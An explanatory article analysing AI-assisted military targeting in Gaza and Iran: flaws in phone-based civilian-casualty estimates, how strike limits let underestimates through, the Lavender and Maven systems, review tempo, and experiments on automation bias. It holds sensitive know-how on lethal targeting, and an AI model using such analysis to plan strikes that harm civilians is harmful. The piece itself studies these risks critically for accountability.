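Officers can estimate what share of people have left an area by comparing current phone activity with earlier activity, even though children and many old people have no phone, which critics treat as an obvious flaw. Gaza had about 1.04 million active mobile subscriptions before the war, roughly one for every two people. As long as that ratio stays the same, a fall of half in phone activity still means that half the people have gone. The comparison fails if those who stay own fewer phones per person than those who leave, which is likely if the old and disabled find it hardest to travel.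 The soldier's version is more prone to error because it treats a count of phones as a count of people unless somebody corrects it.

Power cuts cause a larger error. Suppose half of a sector's people remain, but half of their phones have run out of battery. Phone activity falls to 25% of its pre-war level, so the formula estimates two or three people in a ten-person house that should, on average, hold five. The sector would now qualify for a green light, although nobody else had left. Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza, and the territory's only power station had stopped working, so power cuts were routine during the war.

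The population figures may also have been old. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data for all 620 sectors, apparently published by mistake, in the source code of the Israeli military's evacuation website. The figures matched a ten-year-old census, although the researchers could not confirm how the military used them. According to Just Security, more than a quarter of Gaza's people were not yet born a decade earlier. If a family had grown from 10 to 13 since the census, an estimate based on the old figure would be almost a quarter too low. In the soldier's version, the estimate could instead be too high, because dividing by too small a population makes a district look fuller than it is.

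An estimate can also be out of date by the time of the strike. Eight officers told The New York Times that hours often passed between the assessment and the strike. In November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer with links to Islamic Jihad seven hours after officers had last checked where the target was and who was nearby. The strike killed two women, and the money changer had already left.

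From November 2023, senior American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model was leading to catastrophically imprecise assessments. Israeli air force analysts also urged colleagues to check for civilians with drones more often. The Israeli military did not answer the newspaper's questions about the model, but it told The Washington Post that its AI tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate. Comparing predicted and actual deaths could show how accurate the estimates were, but 11 officers said the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike.

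### A correct average and a full house

Statistical estimates can be more accurate than traditional intelligence. In the Second World War, Allied mathematicians used serial numbers from captured German tanks to estimate that Germany was building 246 a month. Intelligence reports had put the figure at 1,400, and German records later showed that it was 245. Just Security cites this as a parallel to the Israeli method, but the mathematicians only had to estimate a total, not how many tanks were in a particular shed. The phone model might estimate the population of a sector quite well and still be useless for one building, because people under bombardment do not spread out evenly.

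In a hypothetical neighbourhood, 1,000 people live in 100 houses, ten to a house. Half of them leave, and the other 500 gather in 25 houses, perhaps because those have cellars or water tanks. With the correct departure rate, the model estimates five people in every house. That is the correct average, but 75 houses are empty and the other 25 hold 20 people each.

If bombs fell on these houses at random, the errors would cancel out, and planners would be right to predict 500 people in the path of 100 strikes. But a force hunting people strikes where it thinks they are. If officers have correctly traced a fighter to a house, that house is occupied, so it holds 20 people, four times the model's estimate of 5. With a limit of 10 per strike, an officer could approve strikes on all 25 occupied houses, even though each would contain twice the permitted number.

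Uneven crowding makes this worse. Suppose the 500 people instead occupy ten houses of 40 and twenty houses of five. The average occupied house holds about 17 people. But four-fifths of the people are in the houses of 40, so a fighter who is as likely as anyone else to be in any particular house will be in a house of 33 on average. Fighters may avoid crowds, or families may avoid fighters, and either would lower that figure.

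For example, 16 relatives lived in the Malaka family's house in Zeitoun, on the edge of Gaza City, before the war. By 16 November 2023 dozens more had moved in, and 52 people were on the bottom two floors when an Israeli strike hit the house. Two surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead. The military said it had been aiming at a Hamas tunnel.

The formula multiplies a building's pre-war residents by the share who stayed in the area. Most people had left, so it would have given only a handful of civilians in the house. Even if nobody had been counted as leaving, it would have given 16, less than a third of the true number. The result can't exceed the pre-war figure unless the whole sector is busier than before, so the formula misses people who have moved into a single building. Tracing the residents' phones might not have helped either, because Gaza had lost phone reception several hours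 earlier.

The American density tables have the same weakness, as the crowded houses at Tokhar showed. Image recognition would only partly correct it, because drones cannot see people indoors.

### A limit lets the underestimates through

Even a model with no overall bias can lead to more deaths than planners expect, once a force uses it to decide which strikes to approve. Suppose houses hold 10 or 30 people equally often, and each estimate is wrong by half, upwards or downwards with equal probability. An officer may approve any strike with an estimate of up to 20. Four cases are equally likely:

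| People in the house | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Officer approves |
| 10 | 15 | Officer approves |
| 30 | 15 | Officer approves |
| 30 | 45 | Over the limit |

Across all four cases, the model is right on average, with both the estimate and the number of people averaging 20. But in the three cases that the officer approves, the average estimate is 11.7 and the average number of people is 16.7, or 43% more. The gap arises because the limit excludes the case where the model overestimates a crowded house but not the case where it underestimates one. One of the three approved strikes hits a house of 30 people, well over the limit.

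When an officer sees an estimate of 15 in this example, the best guess is 20 people, because half the houses with that estimate contain 10 and half contain 30. An estimate of 5 always means 10 people, and an estimate of 45 always means 30. A model can therefore be unbiased across all the houses and still mislead the officer at almost every figure it produces. Correcting this requires records of how earlier estimates compared with the actual numbers.

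Any uncertain estimate has this problem, including one that an analyst works out by hand. Software can make it worse by making estimates easier to repeat. The Washington Post describes an Israeli app called Map It that gave real-time estimates of potential civilian casualties in an evacuated area. Suppose such an app makes an independent error each day, and officers strike on the first day the estimate falls below the limit. A house of 30 people then has a 50% chance of being struck on the first day, 75% by the second and 87.5% by the third, even if nobody leaves. Power cuts and patchy reception would cause errors that vary like this, but errors with a lasting cause, such as residents who own no phone, would not.

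Clustering and selection also reinforce each other. Houses meet the limit most easily in sectors that look nearly empty, where the remaining families may have the most reason to shelter together.

### Where software could improve the estimate

Lewis and Ilachinski argue that the same technology could protect civilians. They had studied several thousand incidents of civilian harm and looked for causes narrow enough for software to address.

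An estimate can go out of date before the attack, and no standard tool checks whether the place has changed. One proposal is for software to compare the images used for the estimate with the latest ones and alert the crew to differences, such as extra cars beside a house. It could also check a whole target database and flag buildings whose appearance no longer fits their label. At the school in Minab, the new fence, public entrances and sports field were all visible from above.

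Israeli intelligence has already shown that software can find changes of this kind. The Washington Post reported that Israeli image-recognition tools searched years of satellite pictures for tiny changes in farmland that might reveal a buried rocket launcher or a new tunnel, cutting a week's work to 30 minutes. But the Israelis were looking for targets. A program to find unlisted schools or shelters would need examples of them to learn from, and somebody would have to request such a program. Lewis and Ilachinski wrote in 2022 that they did not see militaries seeking out tools to protect civilians.

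Another proposal is software that alerts drone operators when someone approaches the target area. Operators often zoom in on the target just before firing and lose sight of its surroundings, which the software could keep watching. In the Kabul strike of August 2021, the team failed to notice a child, and such an alert might have made them pause. It would need to come early enough for the crew to hold fire or steer the weapon away.

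The Kabul strike also shows how better pattern-of-life analysis might help. The white Toyota reportedly stopped at the office of a humanitarian organisation that day. American analysts look for visits to suspected enemy sites but had no equivalent process for places that suggest a person is harmless. A program could check for both kinds of place equally thoroughly. That would have addressed the mistake about the driver, which an alarm for passers-by could not. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* sorts more than 2,000 incidents into 12 pathways to harm, and a tool that blocks one pathway may not affect the others.

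The evidence that these tools work is limited. Lewis and Ilachinski matched 26 protective measures with 33 kinds of AI application, and found more applications for civilian pattern of life than for any other measure. But they relied on their own judgement, so the matches show where they think AI could help. In the only field trial they mention, Australian forces tested software that recognises protective symbols such as the red cross, which a crew may miss through an infrared camera, and found it useful.

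AI could also help planners estimate harm that the American formula omits. In *Deciding under algorithms*, the legal researcher Geairon describes how a model of the power grid could estimate how long an attack on a substation would leave homes, hospitals and water pumps without electricity. Civilian engineers already use such models to plan for blackouts. The military versions remain largely undocumented, and Geairon warns that they can create an illusion of precision. Wartime data rarely include improvised repairs or informal supply routes, and a model may give little weight to the loss of a school because it is hard to measure.

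Better data on past strikes would help all of these tools. Just Security suggests checking statistical estimates against drone footage before an attack and using the results of post-strike reviews to update the formula. Morais Figueiredo and Lewis (2025) likewise argue in *Leveraging Data to Reduce Civilian Harm during Military Operations in Populated Areas* that militaries can identify and manage specific risks better if they collect data on the harm they cause. In the invented neighbourhood of 100 houses, a few accurate counts would be enough to show the model's error, because every occupied house would contain four times the predicted number of people.

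The benefit could be large. In the example with houses of 10 and 30 people, suppose better data cut the error from a half to a fifth. The estimates for a house of 30 would then be 24 or 36, both over the limit, so the officer could approve only the strikes on houses of 10. For every four houses considered, the number of people in houses approved for strikes would fall from 50 to 20. This assumes that the limit stays the same and that no superior approves the strikes the officer would then have to refer.

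## What happens to human review when targets arrive faster?

In the examples so far, an officer weighs one strike at a time and takes as long as needed. This is unrealistic when software proposes targets faster than people can check them.

Suppose ten analysts work ten hours a day and spend an hour on each proposed target, so they review 100 a day. New software raises the number of proposals to 1,000 a day. If the analysts still spend an hour on each target, 900 are left unreviewed on the first day and 6,300 after a week. To review all 1,000 each day, they can spend only six minutes on each. The military can avoid both outcomes only by adding 90 analysts or discarding nine in ten proposals without review.

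Intelligence goes stale while targets wait in the queue for review, and a commander at war will want to know why thousands of suspected enemy positions haven't been attacked. The easiest way to clear the queue faster is to spend less time checking each target.

*The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book published under the pen name Brigadier General Y.S., calls people a bottleneck both in finding targets and in approving them, and proposes AI as the solution. +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation published with the Hebrew-language site Local Call, identified the author as the commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200.

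Software can speed up targeting without weakening human review. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it, according to CSIS. Suppose a target once took 100 hours, three of them for analysis, and software now does all the gathering. In the same 100 hours, commanders could have their staff analyse 33 targets for three hours each or one target for the full 100.

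So far the military has mostly publicized how many fewer people it needs for targeting. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. The smaller team also has about a hundredth as many people who could notice a mistake.

### Gaza: the Gospel and Lavender

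Targeting tempo is the number of targets proposed, reviewed and struck in a given time. Israel had raised its tempo well before October 2023. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told Ynet that an AI-based targeting unit produced 100 new targets a day in Gaza during the May 2021 war. He said staff might previously have produced 50 in a year.

The Gospel is used to identify buildings as targets, and Lavender to identify people. The military has been fairly open about producing targets in bulk. The Times of Israel reported that, about a week into the ground offensive of autumn 2023, the military said its target centre had found some 1,200 new targets, with hundreds of soldiers using AI and automated tools. If "hundreds" meant 300 people working ten hours a day for seven days, they had an average of 17.5 person-hours per target. High output therefore doesn't prove that the work was hasty,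 but one person who had worked in the targeting unit compared it to a factory and said there was no time to study a target in depth.

Lavender is far more contentious, and most of what the public knows about its use comes from the +972 investigation. Its reporter spoke to six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and been directly involved with AI-generated targets. The military replied to the magazine and also issued a longer statement, which The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024).

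| Claim | Who makes it | The Israeli military's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants | Four of the six officers | No such kill list exists; Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence |
| An officer spent about 20 seconds on each name | One senior officer, "B." | Analysts must examine every target independently |
| The only required check was that the target was a man | B. and other officers, number not stated | As above |
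| About 10% of the people marked were not Hamas fighters | B. and other officers, citing an internal check | The military does not use AI to identify militants |
| Forces preferred to bomb suspects in their homes | Several officers, including "A." | It rejects any claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people at home |
| Forces used only unguided bombs on junior suspects | Three officers | The clear majority of its munitions are precision-guided |

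Some of these answers do not directly contradict the officers, because they describe what the military's directives require rather than what the officers say they did. But the military's denial that it uses AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. The head of Unit 8200's AI centre, introduced as "Col. Yoav", described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, ranks them and applies a threshold. The colonel said that people make the final decisions.

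*Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) compares the two accounts and notes that the military does not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The dispute is mainly over how closely people checked those targets. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the evidence suggests the military favoured speed over accuracy, but that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

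### From a score to a strike

According to the officers, Lavender drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. It scored nearly everyone from 1 to 100 on their similarity to known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

The general's book lists signs that such a program could use, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. If Lavender relied on signs like changes of phone or address, the war would have raised civilians' scores, because people under bombardment lose their phones and flee their homes.

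About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90% had links to Hamas. Commanders then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the raw intelligence behind each name. A sample of that size can measure an error rate reasonably well. If 10% of 300 names were wrong, the usual margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points either way.

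However, the result holds only for the kind of list that the staff sampled. B. said that on days when officers ran short of targets, they attacked at a lower threshold. Suppose a list has 20,000 names, of which 2,000 are wrong, and officers lower the threshold and add 10,000 weaker matches, of which 3,000 are wrong. The error rate rises from 10% to nearly 17%, but anyone who relies on the original sample still thinks it is 10%.

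"Wrong" was also loosely defined. A source who had worked with Lavender's data science team said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom the source did not consider militants. If the people checking the sample used an equally broad definition of "militant", they would have counted some civilians as correct matches.

According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a Hamas member had given a phone to a son, an older brother or another man. The remaining human check could not catch these mistakes, because an officer who listened only for a male voice would approve the target every time.

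Once officers had a name, tracking programs such as "Where's Daddy?" followed the person and sent an alert when they entered the family home. An officer then marked the house for bombing. Because the number of attacks had dropped, one source added about 1,200 people to the tracking system without asking a superior. The source later thought this was a serious decision for someone of that rank. Sources also described bombs hitting homes when the target was not there, because nobody had checked in real time.

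### What commanders chose

Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 person-hours at 20 seconds each, or 37,000 person-hours at an hour each. Twenty officers working ten hours a day would finish in just over a day at the faster rate and 185 days at the slower one.

B.'s account suggests that the 20-second check reflected what commanders asked for more than the limit of what officers could do. B. reported doing dozens of these checks a day. Sixty of them would take 20 minutes, while a ten-hour shift would allow ten minutes for each, though B. no doubt had other work and each strike still needed an examination of collateral damage.

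Commanders had also created the demand for so many names. In earlier wars, Israel reserved home assassinations for senior militants, and officers went through a long process to establish each one's identity, rank and whereabouts. After 7 October, the high command extended such attacks to every member of Hamas's military wing and accepted more civilian harm in each. Using Lavender did not require either change, or striking people at home. It had previously been an auxiliary tool, and officers could have used the same scores as leads for a slower investigation.

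Two of the officers defended the practice. One argued that a junior militant was not worth an intelligence officer's time, so the military had to accept a margin of error. Under this reasoning, officers spend less time checking targets who matter less to the attacker. But a civilian loses as much when the software wrongly marks them as a junior militant as when it marks them as a commander. Killing a junior fighter also justifies less harm to bystanders, which leaves less room for error.

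B. argued more convincingly that a statistical method was easier to trust than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October, and grief and anger could well make a human review worse. But the same pressures also affected how officers used the software. B. said that superiors shouted at officers to bring more targets, and the officers responded by lowering the threshold.

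The sources disagree about how long the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted. One officer, "E.", said it stopped after a week or two, mainly to save bombs. But permission to rely on Lavender reportedly came only about two weeks into the war, and another source said the tracking lists grew to tens of thousands some weeks later. By April 2024, sources said, the military was no longer mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes.

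Taking 10% of 37,000 doesn't give the number of people killed by mistake, because 37,000 was a peak that changed with the threshold, and it counts people marked, not people attacked. The IDF's *32,000 Air Targets Struck* (2024) reports that in six months of war the military hit about 32,000 targets from the air in Gaza, or some 180 a day, and that its target centre newly marked just over 3,600 targets. The 3,600 figure may count sites instead of people, so it doesn't settle the dispute over Lavender.

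### The tempo claimed in Iran

Nearly all the figures for the Iran war come from people with an interest in a high number.

| Claim | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| More than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours | US Central Command (CENTCOM) and General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| More than 1,250 in the first 48 hours | Central Command |
| More than 5,500 by the 12th day | Admiral Cooper, head of Central Command |
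| More than 13,000 by 6 April | Central Command |
| Ten times what was possible before Maven | CSIS |
| A further fivefold gain in speed from language models | An unnamed official of the US agency for satellite intelligence, quoted in Katrina Manson's book |
| Planning for twice as many targets as in the 2003 Iraq war, done by one person in two weeks | Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer |

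A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. That is the rate at which weapons hit, but staff may have approved the targets long before. The Sentinel, an Indian newspaper, quotes Caine as saying that the attack followed months and in some cases years of planning. The strike totals are consistent with the military having started with a stored list. WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* implies only about 250 strikes on the second day, and the total in CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) averages about 340 a day up to 6 April.

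Former officials told Albergotti (2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*) that the United States has built up its list of fixed targets over decades, and that reviewers look at each one again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If 20 reviewers had been on duty around the clock for 48 hours, they could have spent nearly an hour on each of 1,000 targets. The actual number of reviewers is not public.

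Other accounts describe a much more hurried process. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry into the Minab strike said the order for an overwhelming first blow left less time to finalise targets. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), staff in past conflicts needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. The New Indian Express reports that after negotiations with Iran collapsed, staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets within days.

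Sankar's claim, which Democracy Now! broadcast, is the most extreme. Sankar said that about 1,000 targets in the 2003 war took 50 to 100 people six months. At 40 hours a week, that is 52 to 104 person-hours per target. One person planning 2,000 targets in two weeks, working ten hours every day, would have 4.2 minutes for each. Sankar sells the software and meant this as praise. Even if the claim is accurate, it doesn't show how much of the time cut had been spent copying data between systems and how much had been spent thinking about the target. Manson said on the same programme that AI was not solely responsible for the first day's total.

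Haste was not the only problem in the review of the school in Minab. After an analyst noted changes there in 2019, others reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the targeting database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). A later, faster review also failed. Extra time helps only if reviewers use it to look at fresh evidence.

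By the time of the strike, the Pentagon had also cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten members to one. If that person had tried to check 1,000 targets over three 12-hour days, they would have had about two minutes per target, compared with 22 for the full team. But commanders did not involve the team in planning, and none of its members looked at the Minab site. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting, an optional outside check of the intelligence behind a target.

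Ynet reports that Israeli military intelligence, by contrast, expanded its targeting staff before the same war, while its list of possible targets in Iran grew by hundreds of percent. Without a figure for the growth in staff, outsiders can't tell whether each target got more attention or less.

### Why a person's approval settles little

American and Israeli officials both answer concerns about AI by pointing out that a person makes the decision. How much protection this gives depends on how many mistakes that person catches. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them are wrong, and a careful reviewer would catch 80 of those errors while a hurried one would catch 20.

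| Proposals | Wrong proposals | Errors left if the reviewer catches 80% | Errors left if the reviewer catches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |

A human approves every strike in all four cases. At ten times the volume, even the careful reviewer lets through 200 errors, more than the hurried reviewer did at the original volume.

The worst result comes when the same staff must review ten times as many proposals and their work suffers. If the share of errors they catch falls from 80% to 20%, the number of errors they approve rises from 20 to 800, a fortyfold increase. If they reject no correct proposals, the force also hits ten times as many real targets, but wrong strikes per 100 valid ones still rise from about two to about nine.

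If the software's error rate stayed at 10%, reviewers would have to catch 98% of the mistakes to keep the total at 20 missed errors in 10,000 proposals. If the error rate fell to 1%, they could keep catching 80%. Neither military has published the share of errors its reviewers catch, so an assurance that humans decide doesn't show which row or column applies.

Adding stages of approval helps less when reviewers rely on the same information. If five people check each target independently and each catches half of the errors, only about three in 100 errors get through. But if all five rely only on the same database entry, an error in that entry can get past all of them as easily as it would get past one. The Minab site went through a process with roles for intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, and confidence in its military label stayed high throughout.

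The number of stages that involve a person is falling. In an interview in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson said that Maven's developers had counted six points in their decision cycle where a person was involved. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one the person was becoming a supervisor. This comes from reporting in 2023 and 2024, so the balance may have shifted further. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which could mean only supervision. Manson noted that the policy does not promise a human in the loop.

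One army targeter's experience suggests that a reviewer's role can shrink even when the formal review stage remains. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the soldier distrusted the software at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as targets appeared, with little idea why it had flagged them. Experiments on deference to machines can show better than one anecdote how common this is. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 also warned that human approval might not amount to control, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

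### The military case for speed

Delaying a strike for review can save civilian lives, but it can also lead to civilian deaths if the target escapes and attacks. Manson told Democracy Now! that in 2022 American analysts using Maven alerted Ukraine to what they took to be a Russian mobile missile launcher, and that Ukrainian forces hit it 18 minutes later. An hour-long review would have given the launcher time to leave, and perhaps to fire on a city first.

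This argument is much weaker for a building, such as the compound in Minab, which had been in the same place for years. The Pentagon wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, which requires many strikes at almost the same moment, but staff can review the targets earlier. In NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, distinguishes rushing to hit pre-planned targets in a war one has chosen to start from responding to an attack without time to plan.

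Planners might also save time without cutting human review. CSET argues that AI tools could shorten the US military's 72-hour cycle for planning daily air missions and require fewer people, while maintaining quality and human judgement, but that they also bring new risks. The proposal depends on using the software for routine work and leaving enough time for decisions.

Commanders also want speed to protect their own troops. Ten days into the Iran war, Caine said Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83% and ballistic missile attacks by 90%, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. At least seven American service members had died by then, some of them in a drone attack in Kuwait, so destroying launchers early mattered. The Washington Post's sources, quoted by the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, credited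 Maven and Claude with reducing Iran's ability to strike back. Caine's figures cannot show how much of the decline was due to AI, because the United States had also sent bombers, stealth fighters and warships, and Iran may have been saving its missiles.

The broadest claim is that faster targeting wins wars sooner, which would spare civilians months of fighting. The Iran war has so far not supported this. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that by July, Cooper had told the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. In late November, nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces and tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. The war does not disprove the claim, because a slower campaign might have lasted as long or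 longer. But once a force has run out of good targets, finding targets faster can't end the war sooner, and it gives staff a reason to accept worse ones.

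## Do people defer to a machine's recommendation when lives are at stake?

Deference becomes automation bias only when people rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, so a targeter who accepts one recommendation after another isn't necessarily biased. If the software is right 999 times in 1,000, checking its recommendations will seldom change the decision, but if it is right nine times in ten, about one in ten of the accepted recommendations may kill the wrong people.

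### Too much trust and too little

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for CSET, describes two forms that automation bias usually takes. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong recommendation, for example by approving a strike on a grain lorry that software has mislabelled as a missile launcher. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. If they left the Minab file unchecked because no warning appeared, that was an error of omission.

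Both errors become more likely when people stop watching closely. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tested the company's Autopilot and admitted to driving past exits while absorbed in emails and calls. Although the car had not given McNeill bad advice, he would probably have been slow to notice a problem on the road.

A military that audits its approved strikes can find errors of commission, in which someone accepted a wrong recommendation, because it has a record of the recommendation and of who accepted it. Errors of omission are harder to trace because they leave no such record, as when the software fails to mark a clinic and nobody looks for it.

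Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias: people reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. This can also lead to civilian deaths, for example if software warns that a supposed barracks now has a playground and an officer who has seen three false alarms that week ignores the warning. Teaching officers to distrust software in general would make that mistake more likely.

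The usual military example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. In the CSET study, Kahn and colleagues report that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, while the crew reported a military one descending. They treat this as an example of bias against automation in a crew under extreme stress.

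*Machine Failing* (Ding 2024), a study of software in military accidents, gives reasons to doubt that reading. In one reconstruction, the computer changed the airliner's track number without alerting the crew, and the old number went to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Sailors who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about the American aircraft instead of the airliner. If that is what happened, the crew believed the computer and was misled by how it presented the information.

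### Random advice about whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the most alarming laboratory results. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each, each marked with a symbol for "enemy" or "civilian ally". They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried.

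After participants answered, a robot that had introduced itself as fallible agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire. The researchers had shown them photographs of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They had also told participants that sparing an enemy would lead to innocent deaths, so participants could not avoid harm by never firing.

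| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 American adults |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Went against their first identification when deciding whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

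The last figure is worse than guessing because a random adviser is usually wrong when it disagrees with someone who is usually right. A participant who is right 65% of the time is also right in about 65% of the cases where the adviser disagrees, so the adviser is right in only 35% of them. A participant who always deferred in those cases would have scored about 35%, compared with about 65% for one who never did.

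Participants also became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale when the robot agreed with them, even though it agreed or disagreed at random. An officer may feel the same unwarranted reassurance when the software's recommendation matches a view the officer has already formed.

The robot's appearance mattered little. A life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than the same figure on a screen. In the online experiment, a plain machine that gave its verdicts in a text box changed people's minds in 65.1% of disagreements, compared with 67.9% for the talking humanoid. Most military software looks more like the text box, but its plain appearance may do little to keep operators from deferring to it.

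Participants were less willing to change their answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian", which suggests that people may resist bad advice to kill somewhat more than bad advice to hold fire.

The experiment has important limits as a guide to targeting. The researchers set the difficulty in advance so that people would feel neither certain nor lost, and a harder or easier task would have changed how often they reversed their decisions. Participants could also check the machine's advice only against their memory of a picture they had seen for 0.65 seconds. Seeking a second opinion is sensible in that position, and they could not learn that the advice was useless because nobody told them which answers were right.

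The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison. Some of the reversals must have happened because people often reconsider when somebody disagrees with them, and the experiment cannot show how much of the effect was specific to machines. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they call for tests with people who have relevant expertise.

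### Does knowing about AI help?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) included a human adviser in its survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, among them the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at ten pictures of aircraft, for 7 or 10 seconds each, and decided whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer.

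The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and they randomised whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the rate was 20% among those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a little more, and 16% among those with the most. The researchers see this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

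The differences are modest, and the results for the most expert participants may be based on few people. Only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly. The figures also include people who changed their answers to follow good advice, so switching was not necessarily a mistake.

A separate analysis looks at how many of the changes were corrections. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share was about half for those who knew least about AI and nearly 70% for those who knew most. Knowing more about AI may therefore help people choose which advice to accept, which is more useful than accepting less of it.

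The human analyst was at least as persuasive as the algorithm when both had a record of extensive testing. Although the algorithm was more persuasive when both were still being tested, much of the apparent deference to AI in this survey is deference to advice of any kind.

### The West Point cadets

The study most directly relevant to soldiers is also less alarming. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked for automation bias only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a printed guide to wings and tails.

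| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on an algorithm's advice, as a share of all easier rounds with such advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, as a share of rounds in which the advice was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The adjusted figures are more informative, because nobody can follow wrong advice in a round where the advice is right. Their margins of error, 15.0% to 21.3% for the public and 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets, do not overlap. On either measure, the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice.

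Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in testing, whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm. The adviser's testing record made almost no difference to the young members of the public.

These rates are not directly comparable with the much higher 58% and 67% in the drone experiments. The drone figures cover only cases in which the adviser disagreed with the participant, whereas the West Point figures cover every round with wrong advice, including those in which the participant had already made the same mistake and so had no reason to change their answer.

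If both groups were right as often in the real rounds as in practice, wrong advice would have overturned roughly 35% of the public's correct answers (18.2 ÷ 52) and 11% of the cadets' (8.3 ÷ 77). The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because the practice rounds had no time limit. Even so, the cadets, who had a guide to check against, kept far more of their correct answers than the participants in the drone experiments, who had only their memory.

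People who show little automation bias can still fail to catch a machine's errors. On the same assumption, cadets who received wrong advice would have ended with the wrong answer about 31% of the time. They would already have been wrong before the advice arrived in 23% of cases, and the advice would have changed their minds in the other 8%.

Kahn and colleagues attribute the gap between the cadets and the public to the cadets' military education and lessons on AI, but concede that they cannot prove it. Other explanations are plausible. The public took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT had made AI familiar, and the cadets took it three years later. Fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets completed the survey. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than a coin toss, so many of them had little reason to prefer their own answer. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice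 scores and knowledge of AI, but they could not adjust for the difference in years or for who chose to take part.

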